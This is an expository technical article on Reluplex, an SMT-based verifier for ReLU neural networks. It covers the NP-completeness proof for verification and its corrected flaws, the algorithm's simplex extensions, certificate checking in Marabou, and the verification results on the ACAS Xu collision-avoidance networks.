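# Reluplex and the verification of the ACAS Xu neural networks

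## The verification question and why it is NP-complete

Reluplex is an algorithm that decides whether a neural network can violate a stated property. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) described it in *Reluplex* and tested it on 45 small networks from a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The name is short for "ReLU with Simplex". ReLU is the function that makes these networks nonlinear, and simplex is the standard method for solving systems of linear constraints. The paper also gives a proof that this verification question is NP-complete, which means there is probably no algorithm that is fast on every network. The theorem is correct, but the proof had two flaws, one of which made half the argument vacuous.

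### Networks, phases and queries

A network of this kind computes its output layer by layer. Layer 1 holds the input numbers, and each later layer follows from the one before it:

Vᵢ = ReLU(WᵢVᵢ₋₁ + Bᵢ)

Here Vᵢ is the list of values in layer i, Wᵢ is a table of weights, Bᵢ is a list of constants (the biases), and ReLU(x) = max(0, x) acts on each entry separately. The output layer usually omits the ReLU. Training sets the weights and biases, which stay fixed during verification. Each ReLU is in either the active phase, where it passes its input on unchanged, or the inactive phase, where it outputs 0.

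The obvious way to look for faults is to run the network on many inputs. But a test settles one input, and the inputs form a continuum. Three ReLUs are enough to hide a fault from almost any test plan. The function

(ReLU(x − a) − 2 ReLU(x − a − δ) + ReLU(x − a − 2δ)) / δ

is 0 everywhere except on an interval of width 2δ that begins at a, where it climbs to 1 and drops back. A million evenly spaced tests on [0, 1] can all miss the spike if it is narrower than a millionth. Testing and deliberate attacks can therefore find errors, but, as Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, point out, they cannot guarantee that there are none.

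A verification query consists of a network, a set of linear constraints on its input and a set of linear constraints on its output. The answer is SAT if some input that meets the input constraints produces an output that meets the output constraints, and UNSAT if none does. To check a property, one writes a query that describes a violation of it. For a collision-avoidance network, the input constraints might describe an intruder directly ahead and closing, and the output constraints might require the best score to go to "clear of conflict", the advice that no turn is necessary. SAT then means that there is a counterexample, a specific encounter in which the network gives that advice, and UNSAT means that no such encounter exists within the input limits. If a property can fail in several ways, each way gets its own query.

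Fixing the phase of every ReLU in advance turns the query into a linear program, a system of linear constraints that known algorithms solve in polynomial time. An active ReLU with input z and output y contributes the linear constraints z ≥ 0 and y = z, and an inactive one contributes z ≤ 0 and y = 0. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) notes the limiting case of a network with no ReLUs, which is one linear map plus a constant, so every verification question about it is a linear program.

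Verification is hard because the phases can be fixed in so many ways. A network with n ReLUs has up to 2ⁿ combinations of phases, which is about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for the 300 ReLUs of an ACAS Xu network. Many of these combinations are impossible or trivial. For example, the two-ReLU network ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), which returns x, has four nominal combinations, but its ReLUs can share a phase only at x = 0. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) gives a tighter count. It states that a network with d inputs, ℓ − 1 hidden layers and at most n ReLUs in each layer has at most on the order of n^((ℓ−1)d) linear regions. An ACAS Xu network has five inputs and six hidden layers of 50 ReLUs, so this count is 50³⁰, or roughly 10⁵¹, which is far below 10⁹⁰ but still too many to enumerate. Reluplex avoids the enumeration by choosing a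 phase only when its search requires one.

### The 2017 reduction from 3-SAT

Complexity theory gives the best available answer to whether a cleverer method could avoid the explosion. The class P contains the yes-or-no problems that some algorithm solves in time polynomial in the size of the problem. The class NP contains the yes-or-no problems for which every "yes" answer has a short certificate that can be checked in polynomial time. A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP can be translated into it in polynomial time, and NP-complete if it is also in NP. A polynomial-time algorithm for one NP-complete problem would yield one for all of them. Nobody has found such an algorithm, and most researchers expect that none exists.

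The usual starting point for such proofs is 3-SAT. An instance is a formula made of clauses, and each clause joins three literals (variables or their negations) with "or". The question is whether some assignment of true and false to the variables makes every clause true. Sälzer and Lange use this example:

(X₀ or X₁ or X₂) and (not X₀ or X₁ or not X₂) and (not X₁ or X₂ or X₃)

Katz and colleagues set out to turn any such formula into a network and a query that is SAT exactly when the formula has a satisfying assignment. A fast verifier would then double as a fast solver for 3-SAT. The network has one input per variable, with 1 for true and 0 for false. If the inputs could take only those two values, three small building blocks, or gadgets, would be enough:

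- Negation computes 1 − x.
- Disjunction computes 1 − max(0, 1 − (q₁ + q₂ + q₃)) from the three literals of a clause. The result is 0 if all three literals are 0, and 1 otherwise.
- Conjunction adds up the clause outputs, and the query demands that the total equal the number of clauses, here 3.

When X₀ = X₁ = X₃ = 1 and X₂ = 0, the literals in the three clauses sum to 2, 2 and 1. Each disjunction gadget outputs 1, so the total is 3, as the query requires. If X₃ changes to 0, the third clause has no true literal. Its gadget outputs 0, the total drops to 2, and the input no longer satisfies the query. The ReLU matters because it caps each clause's output at 1. Without the cap, the outputs would be 2, 2 and 0, and the surplus from the first two clauses would offset the missing true literal in the third.

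### Two flaws and their repairs

Network inputs are real numbers, however, and linear constraints cannot confine a number to the two values 0 and 1. If they allow both, they allow everything in between. Katz and colleagues therefore let each input range over [0, 1] and added a further gadget for each one, with ε a very small positive number:

max(0, ε − x) + max(0, x − 1 + ε)

They required its output to lie in [0, ε] and stated that this holds only if x is within ε of 0 or of 1. Sälzer and Lange showed that the claim is false. The expression equals ε at x = 0 and x = 1, falls to 0 at a distance ε from either end, and stays at 0 in between. Its value always lies in [0, ε], so the requirement doesn't exclude any x between 0 and 1.

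As published in 2017, the construction gives SAT for every 3-SAT formula, so it does not establish that verification is NP-hard. If every input is 1/2, each negated input is also 1/2, so the literals of every clause sum to 3/2 and every disjunction gadget outputs 1 − max(0, −1/2) = 1. The network's output then equals the number of clauses, which makes the query SAT. For example, the formula made of all eight clauses on three variables, one for each pattern of negations, is unsatisfiable because each assignment makes exactly one clause false. The network can still output 8, so the query is SAT.

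Sälzer and Lange fix the flaw by replacing the faulty gadget with |x − 1/2| − 1/2, which a network computes as ReLU(1/2 − x) + ReLU(x − 1/2) − 1/2, and requiring the result to be exactly 0. That happens only at x = 0 and x = 1, so every input that passes is a truth assignment, and the three original gadgets complete the reduction. The extended journal version by Katz and colleagues instead keeps the old gadget but requires an output of at least ε/2, which only inputs within ε/2 of 0 or 1 can produce.

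The second flaw is in the other half of the theorem, the claim that the problem belongs to NP. The 2017 proof uses the violating input as the certificate, which can be checked by running it through the network and testing the output constraints. This check is fast only if the input is short to write down. The inputs are real numbers, and the proof doesn't rule out ones with exponentially many digits, which would be too long to serve as certificates.

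Sälzer and Lange instead guess a list of phases, one bit per ReLU, as the certificate. Checking it means solving the linear program that remains once the phases are fixed. The list is short, and linear programming takes polynomial time. This approach also gives the missing bound. A linear program with rational coefficients that has an optimal solution has one of polynomial size, so every SAT query has a counterexample of polynomial size, and the original idea of guessing an input also works. Sälzer and Lange note that the journal version left this second gap open, though they saw no reason to doubt the theorem itself.

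A SAT answer is easier to confirm than an UNSAT answer, because anyone can check a short counterexample with one pass through the network. UNSAT is the answer a safety engineer hopes for, but it has no known form of proof that is short for every query. If one existed, NP would equal coNP, which most complexity theorists think unlikely.

### How far the hardness reaches

Verification remains hard under most of the restrictions that researchers have tried. The difficulty therefore does not seem to come only from the odd construction of the networks in the reduction, which look nothing like trained ones.

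The problem is NP-hard even for networks with one hidden layer. Sälzer and Lange proved this by merging the gadgets into that layer, with a single output that computes the sum of |xᵢ − 1/2| over all the inputs, minus a penalty for each clause whose literals sum to less than 1. With n inputs in [0, 1], the sum reaches n/2 only when every input is 0 or 1, and each false clause then subtracts 1. The query requires an output of exactly n/2. For the example formula, this takes 11 ReLUs and a target of 2. Sälzer and Lange also proved that the problem stays NP-hard when every weight and bias is zero, a fixed positive number or a fixed negative number.

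Fixing both the depth and the number of inputs makes verification easier in principle, because the number of linear regions is then polynomial in the width. But the exponent grows with the number of inputs, and Froese and colleagues proved that enumerating the regions is essentially the best possible method, under the standard assumption that 3-SAT takes exponential time. Restricting the query to a small part of the input space doesn't make the problem easier. Froese, Grillo and Skutella (2024), in *Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks*, proved hardness for one hidden layer and one output on any input region that contains an open set, however small. The networks in their proof have no biases, so scaling down the input scales down the output in proportion. If the output is positive anywhere, it is therefore also positive arbitrarily close to the origin,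 and adding biases can move that neighbourhood into the region the query covers.

Verification is also NP-complete for narrow networks if they are deep. In October 2026, *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (Bournez, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) proved this for networks with four ReLUs per hidden layer and a single input in [0, 1]. Because the variables can't each have their own input, the proof stores the whole assignment in the base-4 digits of one number, with 1 for true and 3 for false. For example, "true, false" becomes 1/4 + 3/16 = 7/16. A block two ReLUs wide, repeated once for each variable, outputs 0 on these codes. The only other inputs on which it outputs 0 lie in tiny neighbourhoods, which a later block corrects. The repeated block forces a continuous input into discrete choices, as the faulty 2017 gadget was meant to do. The problem can be solved in polynomial time at width 1,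 and widths 2 and 3 remain open for inputs anywhere in [0, 1].

Verification becomes harder when such a network runs repeatedly on its own output, roughly as a controller does when it acts step after step. Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026) showed in *Iterated Narrow Networks* that, at width 4 and with no limit on the number of steps, it is undecidable whether the process ever reaches a given region.

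*Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) shows that exact verification remains hard in the worst case even when a little random noise is added to the network's parameters. This rules out the hope that hard instances depend on exact coincidences among the weights, which noise would destroy. Researchers explain the simplex method's good performance in practice by a similar fragility in its bad cases. The paper's model adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 2⁻¹¹, about 0.0005, to every weight and bias, then clips and rounds the result. Under this noise, no verifier that is both sound (its answers are always correct) and complete (it can always reach one) has polynomial expected running time on every starting network, unless randomised algorithms can solve all of NP efficiently. The proof starts from formulas that are either satisfiable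 or leave at least a tenth of their clauses false under every assignment. The gap between the network outputs for these two kinds of formula then grows in proportion to the number of clauses m. The combined effect of the noise also grows in proportion to m, but at a lower rate, and it changes the correct answer with probability at most e^(−m/8).

Capping the number of ReLUs does remove the hardness. With at most k of them, there are at most 2ᵏ linear programs to solve, so the total time is polynomial for a fixed k, as Sälzer and Lange observe. The difficulty therefore lies in the choice of phases. The polynomial bound is of little practical use at k = 300, where the constant factor is 2³⁰⁰.

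All these hardness results concern the worst networks in a family as the family grows. They can't be used to predict how long a verifier will need on a given trained network, and Soltanalian explicitly does not claim that typical trained networks are hard. The input limits in a query often settle the phases of many ReLUs before any search begins. If the limits keep a ReLU's input above zero, that ReLU is always active, and the verifier doesn't need to try the inactive phase. Katz and colleagues expected their algorithm to perform poorly in the worst case, but in their experiments it could ignore or discard many ReLUs, which cut the search space by an order of magnitude or more.

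## How Reluplex extends the simplex method

Reluplex works on a network's linear equations and its ReLUs together, and it assumes that a ReLU is active or inactive only after repairs that need less computation have failed. Katz and colleagues designed it to run inside an SMT solver, a program that determines whether logical formulas can be satisfied when their atoms belong to a theory such as linear arithmetic.

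### SMT solvers and the either-or encoding

An SMT solver has two parts, a SAT engine and a theory solver. The SAT engine handles the "and", "or" and "not" of the formula by picking atoms to make true and backtracking when a choice fails. The theory solver checks whether the chosen atoms can all be true at once. For example, x ≥ 3, y ≥ 0 and x + y ≤ 2 cannot all be true.

The weighted sums in a network and the limits in a query are linear and must all hold at once, so the theory solver can check them without case analysis. ReLUs are different because, as *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (Kuper, Katz and colleagues, 2018) explains, each one becomes an either-or between its two phases in linear arithmetic. The SAT engine has to choose a phase before the theory solver can use the ReLU. In the worst case, the solver works through every combination of phases. Katz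 and colleagues report that this also happens in practice, which limits the approach to very small networks.

Reluplex makes ReLU constraints part of the theory. The theory solver handles y = ReLU(x) as a single atom, without first deciding whether the ReLU is active or inactive, and passes a case split to the SAT engine only when it cannot make progress without one.

### Simplex

The simplex method is usually used to find the best solution to a set of linear constraints. Reluplex needs only the first phase of simplex, which finds a solution or shows that there is none.

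The method first rewrites each constraint as an equation and a bound. For instance, x + y ≤ 2 becomes s = x + y with s ≤ 2, where s is a new variable. The equations form a table, the tableau. Each row gives one variable, which is then called basic, in terms of the non-basic variables. Simplex also keeps a current value for every variable, starting from 0. These values always satisfy the equations, but they may violate the bounds, and the method tries to remove the violations one at a time:

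- **Update.** If a non-basic variable is out of bounds, simplex moves it back. The basic variables that depend on it move too.
- **Pivot.** If a basic variable is out of bounds, simplex can't move it directly. It picks a non-basic variable from the same row that has slack, meaning room to move in the direction that helps, and the two swap roles. Algebraically, it solves the row for the other variable and substitutes the result into the remaining rows. An update can then correct the first variable.
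- **Failure.** If a basic variable is out of bounds and nothing in its row has slack, the constraints have no solution. With s = x + y, s ≥ 3, and x and y both at their upper bound of 1, s cannot rise above 2, so the answer is UNSAT.
- **Success.** If every variable is within its bounds, the current values are a solution.

### Repairing a ReLU before splitting on it

Reluplex represents each ReLU by a pair of variables, b for its input and f for its output. b appears in the equations of the layer before, and f in those of the layer after. The tableau has no equation linking the two, so they can temporarily violate the ReLU constraint, just as simplex lets a variable temporarily violate its bounds.

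Reluplex can repair a broken pair by setting f to max(0, b) or, if f is at least 0, by setting b to f. The variable it changes must be non-basic, so an extra pivot rule makes it non-basic when necessary. To succeed, Reluplex must now make every pair agree as well as satisfy every bound. In the experiments, the program fixed all bound violations before repairing broken pairs. It counted the repairs and pivots for each pair and split on a ReLU when its count reached five, a threshold that Katz and colleagues chose by trial.

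Their worked example has one input x (v11 in the paper), two ReLUs and one output y (v31). The query asks whether an x in [0, 1] can give a y in [0.5, 1]. The equations are

a₁ = −x + b₁  a₂ = x + b₂  a₃ = −f₁ − f₂ + y

where a₁, a₂ and a₃ must all equal 0. Katz and colleagues describe the output of this network as always identical to its input, which is a slip. The weights in their figure, like the equations, give y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), which is |x|. This equals x only when x is at least 0. The example is unaffected because its inputs lie in [0, 1].

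At the start a₁, a₂ and a₃ are basic and every value is 0. The run goes as follows:

| Step | x | b₁ | f₁ | b₂ | f₂ | y | Still wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | y is below 0.5 |
| Update y | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | a₃ is 0.5 |
| Pivot a₃ with f₁, set a₃ to 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | f₁ is not ReLU(b₁) |
| Repair the first ReLU: set b₁ to f₁ | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | a₁ is 0.5 |
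| Pivot a₁ with x, set a₁ to 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | a₂ is 0.5 |
| Pivot a₂ with b₂, set a₂ to 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | nothing |

The second ReLU has input −0.5 and output 0, so it needs no repair. Reluplex returns SAT with x = 0.5 as the witness, after three pivots, one ReLU repair and no case splits. The either-or encoding would have required choosing a case for each ReLU.

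### A query that repairs cannot settle

If x ranges over [−1, 1], no input gives an output in [1.5, 2], since the output is |x|, which is at most 1. Bounding each ReLU separately doesn't rule out such an output, because each ReLU can output anything from 0 to 1, so their sum appears able to reach 2.

The run begins as before. The output bound raises y to 1.5, f₁ rises to 1.5 with it, and the repair sets b₁ to 1.5. This raises x to 1.5, above its limit of 1. Lowering x back to 1 also lowers b₁, so the pair violates the ReLU constraint again. No sequence of repairs can succeed, so the repair count for one of the ReLUs eventually reaches the threshold.

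Suppose Reluplex splits on the first ReLU. In the active branch, b₁ ≥ 0 and f₁ = b₁. Then x is at least 0, the second ReLU receives −x and outputs 0, and y equals x, which is at most 1. In the inactive branch, f₁ = 0, so y equals f₂, which is also at most 1. Both branches contradict y ≥ 1.5, so Reluplex returns UNSAT.

### Bound tightening and conflict analysis

Reluplex can avoid even this split if it tightens the bounds in both directions. Each tableau row limits its basic variable, whose lowest possible value is found by setting the variables with positive coefficients to their lower bounds and those with negative coefficients to their upper bounds. In the last example, the row f₁ = y − f₂ gives f₁ ≥ 1.5 − 1 = 0.5. A positive output means that the first ReLU is active, so x is also at least 0.5. The second ReLU then has a negative input and is inactive, so y = x ≤ 1, which contradicts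 y ≥ 1.5.

Simplex programs often use bound tightening sparingly because it takes time. In Reluplex, however, each ReLU that tightening fixes can halve the remaining search, and Katz and colleagues found this worth the extra time. They tightened the bounds on one variable after every pivot and across the whole tableau once every few thousand pivots. They report that splitting on about 10% of the ReLUs (some 30 out of 300) often fixed all the others.

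When a variable's lower bound rises above its upper bound, the current branch has no solution. Conflict analysis then identifies the split that caused the contradiction. Katz and colleagues give an example with eight nested splits, where the fifth causes the conflict but the solver detects it only after the eighth. The solver can then undo the eighth, seventh and sixth splits at once and skip their other branches.

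"Reluplex: An Efficient SMT Solver for Verifying Deep Neural Networks" also describes a shortcut that gives up some certainty. If the lower bound on a ReLU's input is only a tiny amount ε below zero, the solver may round that bound up to 0 and treat the ReLU as active. Any solution it then finds is still a solution to the original query. But an UNSAT answer no longer proves that the original query has no solution, because the rounding might have excluded one.

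### Soundness, completeness and termination

Katz and colleagues prove that the calculus, meaning the set of rules, is sound and complete. The proof that SAT answers are correct is short. Pivots only rewrite the equations in an equivalent form, updates keep the equations true, and bounds only get tighter, so values that pass the final test also satisfy the original query.

Reluplex answers UNSAT only when the query has no solution. If a solution exists, it lies within all the bounds at the start. Tightening never excludes it, because the new bounds follow from the equations. A case split keeps it in at least one branch, depending on the sign of the ReLU's input. The failure rule cannot apply in that branch, because any basic variable out of bounds must have slack in the direction of the solution. At least one branch therefore never fails, so Reluplex cannot answer UNSAT.

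To prove completeness, it is enough to split on every ReLU and then run simplex on each resulting linear problem with a pivoting rule that is known to terminate. The split rule printed in 2017 is too weak for this argument because it changes only the bounds on b. In the example above, the active branch would allow b₁ = 0 and f₁ = 1.5, which satisfy every equation and bound but not the ReLU. The extended journal version fixes this by adding the equation f = b in the active branch and forcing f to 0 in the inactive one.

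The practical strategy terminates for a similar reason. Reluplex repairs each ReLU only a limited number of times before a split fixes its phase, and there are finitely many ReLUs. The worst-case running time is still exponential, since the problem is NP-complete.

### The comparison with general solvers

Katz and colleagues tested whether the special treatment of ReLUs helped by comparing Reluplex with four SMT solvers and Gurobi, a commercial optimiser. They arbitrarily picked two of the ACAS Xu networks and posed eight simple queries, each to determine whether a given output could reach a given constant. Every solver had four hours per query.

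| Solver | Solved, out of 8 | Time on the solved queries (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Reluplex | 8 | 8, 2, 7, 7, 93, 4, 7, 9 |
| Gurobi | 3 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Yices | 2 | 1, 37 |
| MathSat | 2 | 2,040 and 9,780 |
| CVC4 | 0 | – |
| Z3 | 0 | – |

Katz and colleagues attribute the SMT solvers' poor results to a lack of direct support for ReLUs and the use of exact arithmetic. Gurobi was faster than Reluplex on the three queries that Gurobi solved. According to its logs, Gurobi finished quickly whenever it could avoid case splits and otherwise ran out of time.

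All eight queries in the table were satisfiable, so a solver needed to find only one suitable input for each. Proving a safety property requires ruling out a whole region of inputs, which this comparison did not test.

The encoding given to Gurobi was also simple. It represents the phase of each ReLU by a pair of on-off switches and uses constraints such as y ≤ M × (on switch), where M is one very large constant. Optimisers like Gurobi first let the switches take fractional values. If M is a million, a switch set to 0.00001 already permits an output of 10, so the relaxed problem gives very little information about the network. Computing a smaller M for each ReLU from its own bounds makes the relaxed problem much more informative. Gurobi's result of three out of eight therefore reflects this encoding and is weak evidence of what mixed-integer optimisation can do. The successor to Reluplex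 has an optional mode that tightens the bounds first and then hands the query to Gurobi.

### Floating-point error

The main objection to the 2017 results is that the soundness proof assumes exact arithmetic, but the program used double-precision floating point, which rounds every result. A large query can take millions of pivots, each with multiplications and divisions, and exact fractions would have made them at least ten times slower. A rounding error could in principle make a bound tight enough to exclude a real counterexample and produce a false UNSAT. SAT answers are less at risk because they are easy to check.

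To limit numerical error, Katz and colleagues had the program avoid pivots that divide by very small numbers. After every 5,000 pivots, it also put the current values of the variables back into the original equations and added up the discrepancies. If the total exceeded 10⁻⁶, it rebuilt the tableau from the original one by a short series of pivots, which accumulates much less error than the long series performed during the search. Most experiments needed two rebuilds or fewer. These checks make a gross error unlikely, but they do not limit the effect of a small one, and Katz and colleagues state that the checks do not guarantee soundness. They proposed addressing this by replaying the solution in exact arithmetic or by producing proofs that a separate program can check.

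### Marabou and checkable proofs

The second proposal was realised in Marabou, a verifier that began in 2019 as a from-scratch reimplementation of Reluplex. Wu, Isac and colleagues (2024) report in *Marabou 2.0* that a procedure named DeepSoI has since replaced the Reluplex repairs as the default. DeepSoI adds up how far the current values violate each ReLU and uses a randomised search to bring the total down to zero, whereas Reluplex fixes one broken pair at a time. Marabou still uses case splits and a simplex engine. Version 2.0 was at least twice as fast as an early version on 428 of 745 queries from four applications, and at least ten times as fast on 263.

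*Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (Isac, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) extends Marabou to produce a certificate for each UNSAT answer. The certificate is a tree that mirrors the case splits, and each leaf holds a list of multipliers for the rows of the tableau. Multiplying each row by its multiplier and adding the results gives an equation that no values within the variables' bounds can satisfy. Farkas' lemma guarantees that such multipliers exist whenever a linear problem has no solution, and simplex produces them as a by-product.

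The unsatisfiable example above needs a tree with two leaves. In the inactive branch, the row f₁ + f₂ − y = 0 is enough. With f₁ = 0, f₂ ≤ 1 and y ≥ 1.5, the left side is at most −0.5, so it can't be 0. In the active branch, adding the rows x − b₁ = 0, b₁ − f₁ = 0 and f₁ + f₂ − y = 0 gives x + f₂ − y = 0. The left side is again at most 1 + 0 − 1.5 = −0.5. The bounds on f₂ come from the second ReLU rather than a linear equation, so the certificate lists them as lemmas with their own justification. A checker only has to traverse the tree, multiply and add. Because it never divides, it is less prone to rounding errors than the verifier.

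Isac and colleagues tried this on the 45 ACAS Xu networks with four properties each. Marabou returned UNSAT on 113 of the 180 queries, and the certificates had more than 1.46 million leaves. The check failed on 77 of those leaves, spread over 16 queries. cvc5, an SMT solver with exact arithmetic, then confirmed that all 77 were unsatisfiable, in under 20 seconds each. Producing the proofs added 5.7% to the run time on average. This is good evidence that rounding seldom changes the verdict on these networks, though it does not certify the 2017 runs, which produced no proofs. The certificates also don't cover the simplification Marabou applies to each query before proof production starts.

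Users then have to trust the checker. The first one was itself a C++ program that used floating-point arithmetic, as *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) points out. Desmartin, Isac and colleagues (2024), in *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification*, rewrote it in Imandra, a language for both running programs and proving theorems about them. Their checker uses exact arithmetic, and they proved that if the multipliers pass the test in its core step, the linear problem has no solution. They have proved only some of what is necessary for the rest, such as that the case splits in a tree cover every possibility. The new checker is also slower than the old one.

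The other difficulty is the size of the certificates, which grows with the number of case splits and can be exponential in the number of ReLUs. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) warns that even small networks may need a lot of memory, and *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) addresses how to shrink the certificates. *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (December 2025) proposes a format that is not tied to any one verifier, with certificates made of exact fractions. The verifier can then use any kind of arithmetic, since nobody has to trust it.

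Conflicts found in one query can also speed up later ones. Engineers often ask a series of similar questions about one network, for example to find the largest region around an input in which the output stays the same. Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts*, changed Marabou to save each combination of phases it has shown to be impossible. A later query can reuse these conflicts if its input and output regions lie inside those of the earlier one, because a combination that is impossible in a region is impossible in any part of it. A SAT solver checks each new branch against the saved conflicts. This made verification up to 1.9 times faster on the tasks they tried. Their proof that the reuse is sound assumes that every saved conflict is correct, so a conflict recorded because of a rounding error could also lead to false UNSAT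 answers in later queries.

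## What Reluplex proved about the ACAS Xu networks

Katz and colleagues checked ten properties of the ACAS Xu networks, covering 171 pairs of a network and a property. The property held in 130 pairs and failed in 36, and Reluplex ran out of time on the other five. All ten properties are open-loop, meaning that each concerns a single output of a network. Proving them does not show that an aircraft following the networks' advice will avoid collisions. Bak and Tran later found encounters in which such an aircraft fails to do so (*Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, 2022).

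### The lookup table and the 45 networks

ACAS Xu is the unmanned-aircraft version of ACAS X, a family of systems intended to replace the collision-avoidance equipment that large airliners carry today. The aircraft carrying the system is called the ownship, and the one it must avoid is called the intruder. The system repeatedly chooses one of five advisories: clear of conflict, a weak left or right turn (1.5 degrees per second), or a strong left or right turn (3 degrees per second).

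The designers worked out the advice in advance by modelling how encounters unfold and computing an expected cost, or score, for each advisory in each situation. They stored the scores in a lookup table, and the system chooses the advisory with the lowest score. The first version of the table needed hundreds of gigabytes. *Evaluation of Neural Network Verification Methods for Air to Air Collision Avoidance*, by Manzanas Lopez, Johnson and colleagues, reports that removing entries where the scores hardly vary reduced it to about 2 GB. That may still be too much for certified avionics hardware, so researchers trained neural networks to reproduce the scores in less than 3 MB.

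Each network covers one combination of previous advisory (five options) and time until the aircraft lose vertical separation (nine values from 0 to 100 seconds, with 0 for aircraft at the same altitude). The five inputs are the distance to the intruder, its bearing, its heading relative to the ownship's, and the speeds of the two aircraft. The network outputs a score for each of the five advisories. Each network has 13,305 weights and biases, which take up about 53 kB at four bytes each.

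The networks were research prototypes, and the adopted standard uses lookup tables instead. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (Clavière, Asselin and colleagues, 2020) describes the controller from the standards body RTCA as table-based and the 45 networks as an alternative design. RTCA published the standard as DO-386 in December 2020. The algorithms for its European counterpart, ED-275, are in EUROCAE's *ED-275 Vol. II* (2020). The scope text in GlobalSpec's catalogue of engineering standards also refers to lookup tables. It includes a module for climb and descend advisories, whereas the 45 networks only advise turns.

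### Property 3 as a query

Property 3 states that if the intruder is directly ahead and approaching, the network will not advise clear of conflict. The input limits are:

- **Distance:** 1,500 to 1,800 feet.
- **Bearing of the intruder:** −0.06 to 0.06 radians, which is within about 3.4 degrees of straight ahead.
- **Relative heading of the intruder:** at least 3.10 radians, which is within about 2.4 degrees of the opposite direction.
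- **Ownship speed:** at least 980 feet per second.
- **Intruder speed:** at least 960 feet per second.

The networks' input range caps both speeds at 1,200 feet per second. A violation occurs when clear of conflict has the lowest score, so the query adds four output constraints:

y(clear) ≤ y(weak left)  y(clear) ≤ y(weak right)

y(clear) ≤ y(strong left)  y(clear) ≤ y(strong right)

UNSAT means that on every input in the box, at least one turn scores lower than clear of conflict, though the property does not specify which. Katz and colleagues ran the query on 42 networks and got UNSAT each time, after an average of 11 minutes. They left out the three networks for a previous advisory of clear of conflict and at least 60 seconds until loss of vertical separation, presumably because a turn is not yet necessary.

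### The ten properties and their outcomes

| Property | Encounter | Requirement | Networks | Outcome | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Intruder at least 55,948 ft away and much slower than the ownship | Score for clear of conflict is at most 1,500 | 45 | Held on 41, timed out on 4 | 109.6 |
| 2 | Same as property 1, after a turn advisory | Clear of conflict does not have the highest score | 36 | Held on 1, failed on 35 | 23.0 |
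| 3 | Intruder 1,500–1,800 ft ahead and approaching | Not clear of conflict | 42 | Held on all | 7.8 |
| 4 | Intruder 1,500–1,800 ft ahead, flying the same way but slower | Not clear of conflict | 42 | Held on all | 3.5 |
| 5 | Intruder 250–400 ft away, approaching from the left | Strong right | 1 | Held | 5.4 |
| 6 | Intruder at least 12,000 ft away and at least 40 degrees off the nose | Clear of conflict | 1 | Held | 50.1 |
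| 7 | Any position, heading and speed, with 100 s until loss of vertical separation | No strong turn | 1 | Timed out | – |
| 8 | Intruder behind and to the right, with 100 s until loss of vertical separation, after a weak left | Clear of conflict or weak left | 1 | Failed | 11.1 |
| 9 | Intruder 2,000–7,000 ft away, ahead and slightly to the right, after a weak right | Strong left | 1 | Held | 27.7 |
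| 10 | Intruder at least 36,000 ft away, to the left or behind | Clear of conflict | 1 | Held | 5.5 |

The hours are totals over the networks on which Reluplex finished. For property 1, the total is 394,517 seconds for 41 networks, an average of about 2.7 hours each. The search tree was deepest for property 8, with 69 nested case splits out of a possible 300. The floating-point caveat described earlier applies to the UNSAT answers.

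The difficulty of verifying a property depends largely on the size of its input region. Property 3 covers about one forty-millionth of the networks' input range by volume. Property 7 covers the whole range, and Reluplex could not prove or disprove it for even one network.

### Two kinds of failure

Property 2 failed on 35 of 36 networks, but Katz and colleagues later decided that this was acceptable. The networks strongly favor repeating the previous advisory, which helps prevent the advice from switching back and forth. Property 2 applies only when the previous advisory was a turn, so the networks are biased against "clear of conflict" even when the intruder is far away.

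In this case the specification was at fault, because it left out a feature that the designers wanted. Its definition of a distant intruder is also debatable. The ownship flies at 1,145 feet per second or more, so it would reach a slow intruder straight ahead in under a minute, and a turn is not obviously wrong there. Reluplex can show that a formula fails, but people have to judge whether the formula describes what they want. If they judge this only after seeing the counterexamples, they can explain away one that reveals a real fault as easily as one that comes from a badly written property. An independent reference makes this less likely.

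For property 8, the lookup table served as a reference. Reluplex found a counterexample, an input on which the network disagreed with the table. This confirmed a discrepancy already seen in simulations, which Katz and colleagues said retraining would address.

However, the table is not a perfect reference for all ten properties. Boniol, Brunel and colleagues (2026), in *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams*, checked the properties on the tables, which are split by previous advisory. Properties 1, 2, 5 and 7 failed for some previous advisories, while property 8 held. These results conflict less with what Reluplex proved about the networks than Boniol and colleagues suggest. Properties 5 and 7 failed only after turn advisories, and Katz and colleagues tested both only after a clear-of-conflict advisory. Properties 1 and 2 are about scores, which the compressed tables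 do not contain, so the check must have used different versions of these properties.

A proof about a network covers every point in a range of inputs, while a check on the table covers only the points listed in it. The table has 39 values for each angle, more than 9 degrees apart on average, and the bearing range in property 3 is less than 7 degrees wide, so few table entries can fall inside it.

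Boniol and colleagues also measured how often five of the networks give the same advisory as the tables. The networks matched the tables on 92% to 99% of the states where the tables advise "clear of conflict", but on only 57% to 70% of those where they advise a turn. Compression error may not explain the whole gap. The tables have ten values for the time until loss of vertical separation, but the networks were built for nine, which suggests that the tables are a later version than the one used in training. Even so, the networks' average accuracy can be misleading, since most states need no turn.

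### Local and global robustness

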